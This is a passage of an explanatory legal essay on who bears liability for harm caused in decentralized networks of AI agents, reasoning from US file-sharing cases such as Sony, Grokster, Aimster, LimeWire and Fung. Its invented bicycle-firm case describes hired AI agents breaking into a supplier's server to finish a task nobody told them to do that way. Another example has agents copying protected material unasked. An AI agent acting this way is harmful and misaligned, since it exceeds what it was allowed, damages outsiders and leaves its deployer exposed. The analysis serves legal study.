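# Who is liable for harm caused inside decentralized networks of AI agents

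## The network, the people behind it and the kinds of liability

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions, without a person approving each step. Agents search the web, write and run code, send messages and spend money, and many now pass part of a job to other agents. Sometimes those agents belong to different people and run on different people's computers. They form a decentralized agent network when they work together over a shared protocol (a published set of rules for exchanging messages between computers) and no single party can run or stop the whole.

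Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm. When ordinary software does damage, there is usually a company to sue, because one company wrote the program, sold it and often ran it too. In a decentralized agent network, different people do those jobs. They may not know each other, and none of them may have chosen the act that caused the damage. The loss may fall on the people who wrote the protocol, the people whose computers did the work, the developer of the model or the person who started an agent, and the victim bears it if nobody else does.

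The closest existing guide to who is liable in a decentralized network of AI agents is a set of American lawsuits over peer-to-peer networks, in which users' computers exchange files directly. From 1999 onwards, millions of people used these networks to copy music and films, and record labels and film studios sued whoever they could find behind the software.

### One task, followed through the network

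*SoK* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decentralized agent systems, divides a task into six stages: discovery, negotiation, execution, verification, settlement and dispute. Suppose the owner of a small firm selling bicycle parts types a request to find out by Monday what each supplier charges and has in stock, then goes home.

The firm's agent first looks for other agents to do parts of the job. Under Agent2Agent (A2A), a widely backed protocol for this, every agent publishes an agent card that describes what it can do and how to reach it. Other agents read the card and delegate tasks "without a human brokering the handoff", according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). A handoff is the point at which one agent passes a task, instruction or data to another. The firm's agent makes two handoffs, one to a hired agent that will collect the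 figures and one to another that will write the code to merge them.

The agents then agree on terms and payment. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which the hiring agent deposits its payment in a smart contract. This is a program on a blockchain that holds the money and releases it automatically on proof that the work is complete.

Each hired agent needs a model to do its work. Running a trained model to get an answer is called inference, and Lin and Zhang (2026), in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, set out a system in which strangers' home computers do it instead of a data center. A gateway matches each request to a worker, someone who has signed up a graphics card (GPU) to run models. The worker's machine returns the answer with a signed proof of completion, and worker and gateway both sign a receipt. A random draw, made only after the receipt is in the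 log, decides whether an auditor will check the job, for instance by running it again. The payment stays frozen in the meantime, so a worker who cheats risks losing it. With Lin and Zhang's example figures, checking each worker about once every three days is enough to make cheating unprofitable.

Finally an evaluator, which may itself be an agent, approves the result and the contract pays out. Sun and colleagues warn that the outcome can be wrong even if every step works correctly, because an approval may be little evidence that anyone did the work properly. They also list 17 properties that such a system may need, which cover fake identities, collusion, late payment, leaked data and other risks to the parties to the deal. A bigger gap for victims is that none of these properties protects outsiders from harm caused by the way the job is done. The closest is accountability, meaning evidence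 that ties an action to an identity, and that helps only afterwards. The audits in Lin and Zhang's system don't protect outsiders either, since they test only whether the worker ran the right model, not what the requester does with the answer.

Nobody at the bicycle firm picked the two hired agents. In a June 2026 post on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog, Srinivasan describes one company's agent handing a job to a second company's agent, which calls on a third company's agent. No human chose that combination, and the deployer may not know which agents took part.

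### Who supplies each layer

A protocol author is a person or body that writes or maintains the rules and software that agents use to find, instruct and pay one another. For A2A, that was Google in April 2025. Google then gave the project to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared software, with Microsoft, Salesforce, Cisco and others as founding organizations. In August 2026 A2A joined the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation also hosts. More than 150 organizations back A2A, some of them direct competitors, and the Agentic AI Foundation advertises governance "that no single participant controls". That appeals to engineers, but it makes it harder for someone who wants to sue to find a defendant.

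Node operators are people whose computers carry messages, store data, confirm transactions or run models for the network. The home GPU owners in Lin and Zhang's system are node operators. They can read the prompts that reach their machines, so the system sends them only jobs whose requesters have agreed to this. They also earn very little. At the published prices of BeeNet, a live early version of the system, an owner gets 5.6 cents per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Electricity alone costs about 7.8 cents per million tokens if the GPU handles one request at a time, so an owner makes money only by running many requests at once.

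Lin and Zhang allow one operator to hold several roles at first and give them up later, because a useful service "needs someone answerable for delivery first". Decentralization therefore comes in degrees, and a young network may well have a central company that can see and stop much of what happens on it.

The model provider is the developer that trained and released the model. If it sells access as a service, it receives the requests and can close an account. If it releases an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, it cannot cut off a user's access or take back the copies.

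An agent consists of a model plus instructions, tools and memory. Its owner may have written it or downloaded it ready-made. A deployer is the person or firm that starts an agent for its own purposes. The bicycle firm is a deployer, and so are the owners of the two hired agents, who offer them for hire to earn money and know nothing about bicycles. One company can fill several of these roles, and large companies often do.

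Several systems in use or under construction in 2026 supply parts of this:

- A2A carries work between agents. Huawei has made it the standard link between its phone assistant, Celia, and agents inside apps.
- The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools, databases and applications, where A2A connects it to other agents.
- OpenClaw is a free agent that runs on its user's own hardware, with direct access to files and messaging apps.
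- Moltbook is a Reddit-like site on which only agents are meant to post. Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, counted over 4 million posts from about 185,000 active agents.
- Akash is a marketplace for computing power. Javed (2026), in *Q1 2026 Report*, the network's own account, puts all-time spending on it at $5 million and describes a new program for GPUs in people's homes, along with one-click hosting of OpenClaw.
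- Golem, an older market of the same sort, pays computer owners in cryptocurrency and has processed over a million tasks, according to *SwarmHarness* (2026). The same paper describes Petals, which spread one large open model across volunteers' GPUs in the manner of BitTorrent and had more than 800 contributors at its peak.
- Bittensor pays participants for AI outputs. Validators score the outputs, and *HadAgent* (2026) notes that the scoring is subjective.

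Moltbook is only partly decentralized. Associated Press' *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it's acquiring Moltbook* (2026) explains that users create OpenClaw agents on their own machines and direct them to join. But the site has a single owner, which has been Meta since March 2026. TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook* quotes a Meta executive who valued it as a registry "where agents are verified and tethered to human owners". Meta also plans a much larger network of its own Muse agents, and Yildirim's *Zuckerberg Wants To Build A Giant Online Network Of AI Agents* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg wants billions of them working together. Because those agents would be Meta's own, a victim would know whom to sue.

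### Three ways to share a file

File sharing went through the same range of designs, from a company in the middle to no company at all.

The songs shared through Napster, which started in 1999, were stored only on users' own drives. When a user logged on, the software connected to one of about 150 servers that Napster ran, according to the trial court's *DMCA Ruling*, and added the names of the user's files to an index there. Another user could search the index for a song, receive the address of a computer that had it, and copy the song directly from that computer. If the index went down, the whole system stopped working. Napster could also shut a user out of the system, as the appeals court noted in the 2001 opinion that *Peer-to-Peer and Indirect Liability* reprints.

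Kazaa and Grokster had no central index. Their shared technology, FastTrack, turned users' computers with spare capacity into "supernodes", each holding a temporary index of the files on the computers around it. A rival program, Morpheus, used a technology called Gnutella, some versions of which had no supernodes. In those versions, a search passed from neighbor to neighbor until it expired. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd* (2005) records that neither Grokster nor StreamCast, the company behind Morpheus, ran servers that handled searches or transfers, so neither knew when users copied a particular file. The textbook chapter *Contributory and Vicarious Liability for Peer-to-Peer File Sharing Services* recounts the trial court's finding that Grokster could not stop the copying either.

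BitTorrent, released in 2001, split the work into more parts. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, described the process in *Columbia Pictures Industries v. Fung* (2013). Someone who wants to share a film creates a small "torrent" file, which contains none of the film, only its size, the number of pieces, a code for checking them and the address of one or more trackers. A tracker is a server that keeps a list of who has the film. The torrent file is posted on a website, where other users find it. Their programs get addresses from the tracker and then fetch different pieces from many computers at once. Anybody can write a BitTorrent program, run a torrent site or run a tracker.

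Gary Fung, who ran several torrent sites, said in 2008 that there were over 400 such sites and, without giving a source, close to two thousand trackers. The record shows that a single site mattered little. Users downloaded the torrent file for *Casino Royale* from one of Fung's sites 50,000 times, but that site's tracker registered about 1.5 million downloads of the film, so most of those users must have found the torrent file elsewhere. The Ninth Circuit adds that a technique called a distributed hash table, which spreads the tracker's list among the users, let them do without trackers, though less efficiently.

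| Design | Who held the files | Who held the index | Who could stop a transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Napster | Users | Napster, on its own servers | Napster, by blocking a user |
| Kazaa and Grokster | Users | Supernodes, which were other users' computers | Only the users at either end |
| BitTorrent | Users, in pieces | Hundreds of independent sites, with trackers listing who had what | The users; a site or tracker could withdraw only its own help |

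An A2A network in which agents publish their own cards looks most like BitTorrent, because both have an open protocol, any number of programs that use it, and no central list. BeeNet in its early form is closer to Napster, and its gateway does more than Napster's index did, since it dispatches every job. The comparison with file sharing is imperfect because file-sharing software fetched the file a person had asked for, whereas an agent decides how to finish a job, and the person who asked may have had nothing unlawful in mind.

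### The kinds of liability

*Direct liability* is liability for one's own wrong, such as copying a film without permission. *Secondary liability* is liability for someone else's wrong, as when the landlord of a street market has to pay for pirated discs sold at a tenant's stall. In US copyright law, secondary liability takes two forms.

*Contributory liability* applies to those who help or encourage another's wrong. For example, a company that advertises its program as the way to get new films for free is liable for the resulting downloads. Lower courts used to hold parties liable for significant help given with knowledge of the infringement, but copyright law has required intent since the Supreme Court's decision in *Cox* (2026). *Vicarious liability* depends on a party's relationship to the wrongdoer and doesn't require encouragement. If a delivery driver hits a cyclist on the job, the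 driver's employer is liable. Copyright courts extended this liability beyond employers to anyone who has the right and ability to supervise the infringement and profits from it.

Kinds of liability also differ in how much fault they require. *Negligence* means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care, such as when a shop leaves a wet floor unmarked and a customer slips. *Strict liability* does not require carelessness. If a bottle explodes because of a flaw in the glass, its maker pays the injured customer even if the factory took every precaution.

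The Napster court said that nobody can be secondarily liable unless someone has infringed directly. File sharing easily met this condition because Napster's users were people who infringed directly, but agents may not meet it. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent sets up further agents, which copy large amounts of protected material. None of the agents is a legal person, so nobody can sue them, and the user asked only for a report.

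### A break-in and a loss of $900,000

The bicycle firm's task could go wrong in a similar way. In this invented case one supplier does not publish its stock figures, and without them the comparison is incomplete. To finish the job, the two hired agents break into that supplier's server. The break-in puts its ordering system out of action, and repairs and lost orders cost the supplier $900,000. The other facts are these:

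- The firm asked for the comparison by Monday and gave no instructions on how to get it. It could not pay $900,000 and stay in business.
- The firm's agent chose the two others over an open protocol. A nonprofit foundation maintains the protocol, and its member companies vote on changes. Messages between agents do not pass through the foundation's computers.
- A freelance programmer owns one of the hired agents, and a small software company abroad owns the other. Neither owner had heard of the firm.
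- Both hired agents used the same open-weight model, which ran on volunteers' home computers. Some of the volunteers receive a small fee. They could have read the prompts that reached their machines, and none did.
- No person told any agent to break in, and no person knew of it until the supplier's system failed.

The supplier will want a defendant with money, which rules out most of the people closest to the break-in. At BeeNet's rates, someone running a home GPU that produces 1,600 tokens a second would need more than 300 years to earn $900,000, before electricity costs. The model provider and the foundation's larger members might be able to pay, but they are the furthest removed from the break-in.

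The supplier's claim is also not a copyright claim, so the file-sharing cases do not govern it, and each rule taken from them needs an argument for why it should apply. The argument is fairly good for contributory and vicarious liability, because the U.S. Supreme Court in *Grokster* traced both to common-law principles that reach well beyond copyright. The protection for tools with lawful uses is harder to carry over. The Court borrowed it from patent law in *Sony* (1984), a copyright case about video recorders, citing the "historic kinship" between the two fields. The Court was partly worried that a copyright owner who could sue the recorder's maker would gain control over sales of the machine, but the supplier is asking for its $900,000 back, not for control over the sale of AI agents.

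## Lawful uses as a defence for those who supply a tool

Nearly everything the network did for the bicycle firm was lawful, and so was the request that started it. The foundation behind the protocol, the model provider and the people running GPUs at home can all argue that they supplied a useful tool and that someone else misused it. The best-known American version of that argument comes from Sony v. Universal, a 1984 Supreme Court case about the Betamax video recorder.

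### The video recorder and the staple article

Sony's Betamax video recorder could record one channel while its owner watched another, or record on a timer while nobody was home. Universal and Disney sued Sony in 1976, seeking damages, Sony's profits and an order against further sales, but they sought nothing from the people who did the taping. Sony won at trial and lost on appeal. The Supreme Court then ruled for Sony by five votes to four in *Sony Corporation of America v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984), with Justice John Paul Stevens writing for the majority.

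The Copyright Act had no express rule on liability for another person's infringement, so Stevens turned to patent law, which had one. Under the Patent Act, a seller is liable for supplying a component that the seller knows is "especially made or especially adapted" for infringing a patent. The Act exempts a "staple article", an ordinary commodity with substantial lawful uses. A company that sells steel bolts is not liable when a customer uses them to build a copy of a patented machine. Stevens applied the same exemption to copying equipment. Selling it is not contributory infringement if people widely use it for legitimate purposes, or even if it is merely "capable of substantial noninfringing uses".

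Both sides had surveyed several hundred Betamax owners in 1978, and both surveys found that most people mainly used the machine for time-shifting, which meant recording a program to watch once later and then erasing it. In the studios' survey, 75.4% of owners used the machine this way at least half the time. In Sony's survey, 96% had recorded programs they would otherwise have missed.

Stevens gave two reasons why time-shifting was lawful. First, some copyright owners were happy to allow it. Sports made up 7.3% of all recording, and officials from the four big American team sports told the trial court that they did not mind home taping. Second, home time-shifting was fair use, copyright law's exception for certain unlicensed copying, even when the owner objected, because the studios could not show that it was likely to cost them money.

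His argument for protecting the seller can be set out in five steps:

1. Sony could not choose what its customers recorded, because its only contact with them came at the moment of sale.
2. If the sale alone made Sony liable, the studios would gain effective control over sales of the recorder.
3. Copyright gave the studios rights over their films and programs. It gave them none over recorders.
4. Other people would lose by that control. Universal and Disney together owned well under 10% of television programming, and many other producers welcomed the larger audience.
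5. A tool with no substantial lawful use is different, because nobody loses anything lawful if it goes off the market.

The claim about control is the weakest step. Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for the four dissenters, thought the majority had confused liability with the remedy. He argued that a court could make Sony pay damages or a royalty on each machine without stopping sales of the Betamax. Stevens answered in a footnote that a royalty would only mean the studios were licensing a monopoly they had no right to.

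Blackmun's objection is stronger in the bicycle case, where the supplier wants only its money back. Stevens's only remaining argument is a worry about scale. If a foundation had to pay for every break-in by an agent using its protocol, it might stop publishing the protocol, and all the lawful users would lose it.

### What "capable" means, and how much is enough

Blackmun also objected to the word "capable". He wrote that only "the most unimaginative manufacturer" could fail to think of some lawful use for a copying machine. He would have asked about actual use instead. The seller would not be liable if a significant portion of that use was lawful, but could be if virtually all of it was infringing and nobody would buy the product for its lawful uses alone.

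Later judges moved partway toward his view. In a separate opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's 2005 *Grokster* decision, Justice Stephen Breyer read "capable" as requiring a plausible, not just theoretical, likelihood of lawful use. On that reading, a lawful use need not exist yet, but someone has to show that it is a realistic prospect. The Betamax is a good argument for considering future uses. Its early tapes ran for one hour, too short for a feature film, and in 1984 the industry did not know how much demand there would be for prerecorded films. Watching rented and purchased films later became the main use of video recorders, and the film studios made a great deal of money from it.

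In *Sony*, Stevens declined to say what share of lawful use is enough. Twenty-one years later, the justices in *Grokster* had an estimate of that share but still disagreed about how much was enough. An expert for the film and music companies had sampled the files available through Grokster and classed 75% as infringing and another 15% as likely infringing. Breyer pointed out that this left about 10%, and that the Court in *Sony* had called lawful use substantial when only about 9% of recordings were of programs whose owners had agreed to taping. He also expected the lawful share of file sharing to grow, and listed public-domain films, free software, research data and podcasts.

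Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg thought the Grokster case was very different from the Sony case. The expert had too little information to say what the last 10% of files were, and had not found them to be lawful. The film and music companies also controlled 70% or 75% of what people exchanged, while Universal and Disney had owned a small share of television. And Sony had produced witnesses at a trial, whereas Grokster relied on written declarations, some of them secondhand. The film archivist Richard Prelinger, for example, had declared that he welcomed the sharing of his films through Grokster, but when lawyers later asked him what he understood Grokster to be, he said he had no understanding of it.

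Ginsburg has the stronger argument about evidence. Breyer compares 9% of the recordings people made with 10% of the files on offer, which are different measures. He also leaves out the fair use ruling, which made most Betamax recording lawful, not just that 9%. But Breyer is right that fewer inventors will risk launching a product if they must prove future lawful uses with business plans and profit forecasts.

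Neither Justice Ginsburg's view nor Justice Breyer's won a majority. Chief Justice Rehnquist and Justice Kennedy joined Ginsburg, and Justices Stevens and O'Connor joined Breyer. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously decided the case on inducement instead.

It is also unclear whether a court should judge a whole product or each of its features. Stevens judged the whole recorder, although it had a fast-forward button that a quarter of owners used to skip advertisements. The patent rule he borrowed applies to a "component", which suggests that a court could examine a part by itself. Ginsburg noted in *Grokster* that the lower courts had made a related mistake by not clearly separating the uses of Grokster's own program from the uses of peer-to-peer technology in general. The choice matters a great deal for software, because a harmful feature is easy to bundle with useful ones.

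### Weighing the cost of prevention

Judge Richard Posner (2003), in *In re Aimster Copyright Litigation*, tried to make the rule more exact. Aimster let people swap files over instant-messaging services such as AOL's. Its server found the file and made one user's computer send it to another's. Its software encrypted everything users sent each other, so the company could not see what they were swapping. The only examples in its tutorial were copyrighted music, and its club, which cost $4.95 a month, offered one-click downloads of the 40 most popular songs.

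Posner rejected both sides' readings of *Sony*. The record companies' position implied that one known infringing use was enough to make a service liable, and Aimster's implied that one lawful use was enough to excuse it. He compared Sony to a shop that sells slinky dresses and knows that some of its customers are prostitutes, which does not mean the shop is aiding prostitution. The owner of a massage parlor is aiding it if the staff could give massages but only ever sell sex.

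He himself then thought of five lawful uses for Aimster, including new bands giving away songs and friends exchanging private jokes. All were possible, but the test was how probable they were, and Aimster had no evidence that anyone had ever used the service lawfully.

Unlike Stevens, Posner said that even a service with real lawful uses could be liable if its infringing uses were substantial, unless the provider showed that eliminating or greatly reducing them would be "disproportionately costly". Encryption did not help Aimster. Posner thought the company had blinded itself on purpose, and wilful blindness (deliberately avoiding confirmation of a wrong one believes is probably happening) counts as knowledge. He did not treat encryption as suspect in itself, since privacy has value and businesses want secure messaging. But Aimster lost the point because it offered no evidence that hiding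 traffic from the company itself added important value or saved significant cost.

The court in *Aimster* applied a demanding test, but the case was easy because the company hardly defended itself. *Aimster Loses*, a blog commentary from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, points out how often the opinion mentions arguments that Aimster could have made but did not. The opinion therefore leaves open how Posner would have ruled if a competent engineer had testified that filtering was expensive and that users needed the encryption.

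The designers of an agent network could supply that testimony. Suppose a version of BeeNet encrypted prompts so that the GPU owners could not read them. Customers with trade secrets would want that, and a court following Posner would weigh that benefit. But the encryption would count against the designers if internal messages showed that they had added it to hide break-ins.

### A product sold once and a service that continues

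Justice Stevens emphasized that Sony's contact with its customers ended at the sale. A service provider remains in contact with its customers and can watch what they do and cut them off, as Napster could. In *Aimster*, the record companies argued that the *Sony* decision therefore gave services no protection at all.

Posner agreed with the copyright owners that a provider's ability to prevent infringement was relevant, but said it could not decide the case alone. AOL's messaging service, for example, also carried some pirated files. If AOL were liable for them even when policing them was very burdensome, it could not estimate what it might owe, and it might have to close the service or hand it over to the copyright owners.

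In April 2025 a federal judge in New York applied this distinction to AI. He allowed *The New York Times* to proceed with a contributory infringement claim against OpenAI and Microsoft over what users generate, and noted that the companies, unlike Sony, had an ongoing relationship with their users at the time of the alleged infringement.

*Cox* (2026) removed most of the difference between products and services for contributory liability. Cox sells internet access, a continuous service, yet the Supreme Court still required proof that it intended the infringement. A plaintiff can prove intent by showing that the provider induced infringement or tailored the service to it. A service with substantial lawful uses does not count as tailored, so *Sony*'s test now covers services as well as recorders. Copyright courts probably can no longer apply Posner's cost test to a service with substantial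 lawful uses, because a provider may fail to take a cheap precaution without intending infringement.

Supervision matters in vicarious liability regardless of intent, so a company that keeps the power to cut off its users is still more exposed to this kind of liability than one that has given up that power.

### Four tools from an agent network

A general agent protocol such as A2A passes the test easily because it has wide backing and firms use it for ordinary work like comparing prices. Even Blackmun would have accepted that a significant portion of its use is lawful. If the supplier's only complaint is that the foundation published a protocol that some agents used in the course of a break-in, a court that borrowed the *Sony* test would dismiss the claim.

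The test in *Sony* classifies uses by what people want from the tool. Someone who taped a film to keep wanted a copy of the film. The bicycle firm wanted a price list, so its use counts as lawful even though the agents broke into a server to get it. Every use of a protocol could therefore count as lawful even if agents used it for a break-in every week. The test works for tools that people misuse, but it is little help to a court when a tool does harm while its owner is using it properly, which is the more worrying kind of harm with agents.

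A registry of agents is a harder case. Suppose one lists 10,000 agents and 50 of them openly sell stolen passwords. By number of listings, the registry is 99.5% lawful, a far higher share than Ginsburg or Breyer had to consider. A judge who followed Posner would also ask how much harm the 50 did and what it would cost to delete them, which is probably almost nothing. Under *Cox*, failing to take a cheap precaution would no longer be enough for contributory liability in a copyright case. A court outside copyright would have to choose between the two approaches, and Posner's seems the better fit because removing 50 listings would not harm the other 9,950 agents.

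A module for evading identity checks, such as an add-on that forges documents and defeats the tests websites use to keep bots out, faces a much greater risk of liability. Its author would say that security companies buy it to test their own checks, and some might. But Breyer wrote that *Sony* does not protect descramblers, the devices that unlock paid television signals, "even if one could theoretically use a descrambler in a noninfringing way". If security companies made up one buyer in ten, the lawful share would match *Grokster*'s, but Breyer wrote that 10% might be too little without a reasonable prospect of growth. The author's best defence would be to bundle the module with a calendar, an email reader and forty other features, and ask the court to judge the whole package. The court should refuse, because judging the module separately leaves the other features on the market, so nobody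 with a lawful purpose loses anything.

The open-weight model altered for fraud raises a similar problem. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, divide the making of generative AI into stages and note that the party who fine-tunes a model (trains it further for a particular job) may not be the one who built it. Suppose a developer releases a general model, and a stranger fine-tunes it on thousands of successful scam messages and posts the result. The developer's position is very close to Sony's, because it released a general tool, has no contact with the people who download it, and cannot recall the copies.

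The stranger supplied a different product, which a court should judge separately. The meaning of "capable" matters most here. The altered model can still write recipes and correct grammar, because fine-tuning seldom removes such abilities. If "capable" meant "physically able", the test would therefore protect the supplier of almost any fraud model. Blackmun's version of the test gives a better answer, because nobody would choose the fraud model for its recipes when the original is free and writes them just as well.

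### Asking for a better design instead

Some lawyers would drop the lawful-use test. The copyright scholars Peter Menell and David Nimmer argued in 2007 that Stevens had no good reason to borrow from patent law, because American judges had treated copyright infringement as a tort (a civil wrong, like negligence) since at least 1869. They proposed using a test from the law of defective products instead. A court would ask whether a safer design was feasible when the maker built the product, and whether the harm it prevented would have outweighed any loss of usefulness. They thought Sony would still have won, since the feasible changes to the Betamax would have hurt its users and done little for the studios.

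The case for using this test on AI starts with a strange incentive in the present rules. A developer who keeps in contact with users, filters their requests and bans repeat offenders takes on the kind of control that can lead to vicarious liability. A developer who releases a model and has no further involvement faces much less legal risk.

The version of the test proposed for AI would therefore cover a company's conduct as well as its code. A developer would be liable if it left out an available and reasonable design, policy or process that would have reduced foreseeable infringement, and the omission made the product unreasonably prone to infringement. Courts could look at whether the company attacked its own model to find weaknesses, filtered requests and outputs, cut off repeat infringers and gave outside researchers access. The standard would rise as safeguards improved, unlike a fixed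 list of statutory duties. Supporters admit that secrecy around AI development would make it hard to establish what was feasible at a given date.

Breyer had already given the main reply in *Grokster*, where the film companies wanted the U.S. Supreme Court to weigh such questions case by case. The companies said pirated files were easy to filter out. Grokster said filtering was difficult and inefficient, and several apparently disinterested computer science professors agreed. Breyer saw it as a strength of *Sony* that a judge need not decide which account to believe, because judges have no special ability to predict what is technically feasible when engineers and investors disagree. Inventors would also have to guess, and a wrong guess could be expensive, since copyright damages in 2005 could reach $30,000 for each infringed work.

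Judges can settle engineering disputes with the help of expert witnesses, as they do when someone claims that a car or a ladder should have had a safer design. A better objection to having them judge agent protocols is that designers in 2026 still have very few earlier protocols to compare with their own, whereas a ladder maker can look at decades of other ladders.

The question could be hard to decide in the bicycle case. The supplier might say that every handoff should have carried a list of permitted actions that allowed a hired agent only to read public pages. But the firm gave no instructions about method, so the list would have held whatever default the protocol's designers had picked, and the owners of the hired agents could have written software that ignored it. A judge would have to choose between the supplier's expert, who would call a strict default obvious and easy to implement,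 and the foundation's expert, who would say that it breaks half the useful jobs on the network and stops no agent whose owner disregards it.

In copyright cases, this choice now seems to be up to Congress, because *Cox* requires intent and a poor design does not prove intent. The supplier's claim falls outside copyright, where *Cox* is not binding, so a court could consider better designs straight away.

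## Inducement: liability for promoting the harmful use

The lawful-use defence protects suppliers when the only complaint is that they supplied the tool, but not when they set out to get people to misuse it, which lawyers call inducement. For example, a locksmith may sell lock picks to hobbyists, but loses the defence by advertising the same picks as a way to break into a neighbor's house.

The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously applied this idea to file sharing in *Grokster*, in an opinion by Justice David Souter.

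### Purpose, active steps and somebody else's wrong

Under Souter's rule, anyone who distributes a device to promote its use for infringing copyright is liable for the infringement that results. The distributor must have shown that purpose through "clear expression or other affirmative steps". The rule therefore requires a purpose, active steps, and a wrong that someone else commits as a result.

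Purpose means that the supplier wants the infringement to happen, not just that it expects it. Typical active steps are advertising an unlawful use or teaching people how to carry it out. The Ninth Circuit later held that these steps are the way to prove purpose rather than a separate requirement, but it still required a high degree of proof. Finally, users must infringe, so an advertisement that nobody acts on creates no liability.

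Souter borrowed the rule from patent law, as Stevens had borrowed the lawful-use test, but he also quoted a 1911 copyright decision against a company that had "not only expected but invoked" infringement through its advertising. The judges in that case relied on "principles recognized in every part of the law", so the bicycle firm's victim could rely on the rule too, though it would have difficulty proving the facts.

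### The evidence against Grokster and StreamCast

Both companies gave their programs away and earned money from advertisements on users' screens. Both knew that people mainly used the programs to copy music and films illegally. Souter relied on three further kinds of evidence.

The most important evidence was that both companies courted former Napster users. A StreamCast executive wrote in an internal e-mail that the company would be ready to capture 32 million of them when Napster started charging or a court closed it. A draft advertisement raised the same prospect and asked, "What will you do to get around it?" The record did not show whether StreamCast ever ran the advertisement, but Souter thought this didn't matter because a draft is also evidence of what a company wants. StreamCast's chief technology officer said the goal was to "get in trouble with the law and get sued" because that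 would put the company in the news. The evidence against Grokster was weaker. Grokster had put codes in its website so that people searching for Napster would find Grokster, and it sent users a newsletter promoting its access to popular copyrighted music.

Neither company tried to build a filter. StreamCast also turned down another firm's offer to help monitor infringement, and it blocked the internet addresses of organizations it suspected of monitoring its network.

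The companies also earned more as infringement grew, because more use let them show more advertisements. Souter accepted that some people wanted free copies of Shakespeare, but said that far more wanted Top 40 songs.

He did not give all this evidence equal weight. In a footnote he warned that a missing filter could not establish liability by itself if the product had substantial lawful uses. The revenue evidence was not enough alone either. Both limits are sensible. A telephone company earns more when swindlers make more calls, but that doesn't show that it intends to help them.

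The Court sent the case back, and the trial court found that the evidence proved an unlawful purpose.

### LimeWire: a filter switched off by default

LimeWire, another file-sharing program, first appeared in August 2000. Thirteen record companies sued its maker, and in *Arista Records LLC et al v. Lime Wire LLC et al* (2010), Judge Kimba Wood of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York ruled for them on inducement without a trial.

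Wood relied on five facts about the company. It knew about the infringement, sought out users likely to infringe, helped them do it, depended on them for its income and did little to stop them. The record companies' statistician sampled 1,800 files on the network and classed 93% as copyrighted or very likely to be. Such files accounted for an estimated 98.8% of download requests. From 2002 to 2006 the company bought Google advertisements that appeared in searches for phrases such as "replacement napster". It had tested the program in 2000 by searching for Sinéad O'Connor's song "Nothing Compares 2 U". Its annual revenue rose from nearly $6 million in 2004 to about $20 million in 2006.

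In May 2006 the company added a filter that could recognize copyrighted files, but left it off by default. The company's expert said this gave users flexibility. That was hard to believe, because another filter, which stopped people from sharing songs they had bought in LimeWire's own store, was always on. Before downloading the program, people also had to choose between "I will not use LimeWire for copyright infringement" and "I might", but anyone who picked "I might" could go back and change the answer.

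Wood could not decide on the evidence whether LimeWire had substantial lawful uses, but this made no difference to the inducement claim. Such uses stop a court from inferring a bad purpose from the product alone, but they do not protect a defendant when there is direct proof of that purpose.

Wood also held LimeWire's chairman, Mark Gorton, personally liable, which should worry anyone who leads a small protocol project. The record companies once sought $75 trillion, but Wood called that "absurd" and capped damages at $1.5 billion, according to ABA Journal's *LimeWire Settles Infringement Claims for $105M; Recording Companies Initially Wanted $75T*. The Los Angeles Times' *LimeWire and its former chief executive pay music labels $105 million* (2011) reports the settlement, which came seven months after Wood ordered the service to shut down.

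### Fung: how close the causal link must be

Gary Fung, who ran the torrent sites described earlier, had a defence that LimeWire lacked. He argued that *Grokster* covered only people who distribute a device, and he had neither written BitTorrent nor supplied the program that people used to download films. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument in 2013, in what Platzer and Lundy (2013) describe as the first appellate decision to uphold liability for inducement. The judges gave the example of a copy shop that advertises its willingness to copy protected works, which is liable even though it makes no copying machines. By the same reasoning, the rule could cover someone who runs a registry of agents but writes none of the protocol.

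The evidence of Fung's purpose was strong. One of his sites listed the 20 highest-grossing films then in American cinemas, and clicking on a title brought up an invitation to upload a torrent file for it. Fung personally helped users find films and burn them onto DVDs. He filtered out pornography, which he disliked, and fake files, but not infringing ones. The judges took this as proof that he could filter when he wanted to.

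The harder question was which downloads Fung had caused. He argued, with Google's support, that he should be liable only for infringement caused by his encouraging messages. The film studios said it was enough that people had used his service to infringe, and the judges agreed. Fung could therefore be liable for a download by someone who had never seen the list of films.

The judges admitted that the "possible reach of liability is enormous" and set some limits:

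- The purpose must belong to the organization itself. A stray remark by somebody without authority to speak for it does not count.
- Liability does not reach back to the time before the supplier formed the purpose.
- A supplier can recover its good standing by actively discouraging the unlawful use.
- When several suppliers offer the same service, the victim must connect the harm to the defendant's own service.

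The last limit mattered because hundreds of other sites offered much the same torrent files. The court left it to the trial judge, when setting damages, to work out how much of the infringement Fung had caused.

LimeWire tried a different causation argument, that other illegal services would have induced the same infringement anyway. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Arista Records LLC v. Lime Group LLC* (2011), the court barred the argument at the damages stage. The two rulings are consistent because a supplier may argue that people used somebody else's service, but not that they would have used one if its own had not existed. If agents can find each other through five competing registries, a victim would have to show which one the agents actually used.

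### Winny and Kazaa

Isamu Kaneko, a researcher at Tokyo University, released the file-sharing program Winny in 2002. It had no central server and concealed who had sent a file. Prosecutors brought a criminal case against Kaneko, accusing him of aiding two users, one who had shared 25 video games and another who had shared two films. The Japan Times' *Absurd arrest rectified* (2011) recounts his arrest in May 2004, his ¥1.5 million fine in 2006 and his acquittal on appeal in 2009.

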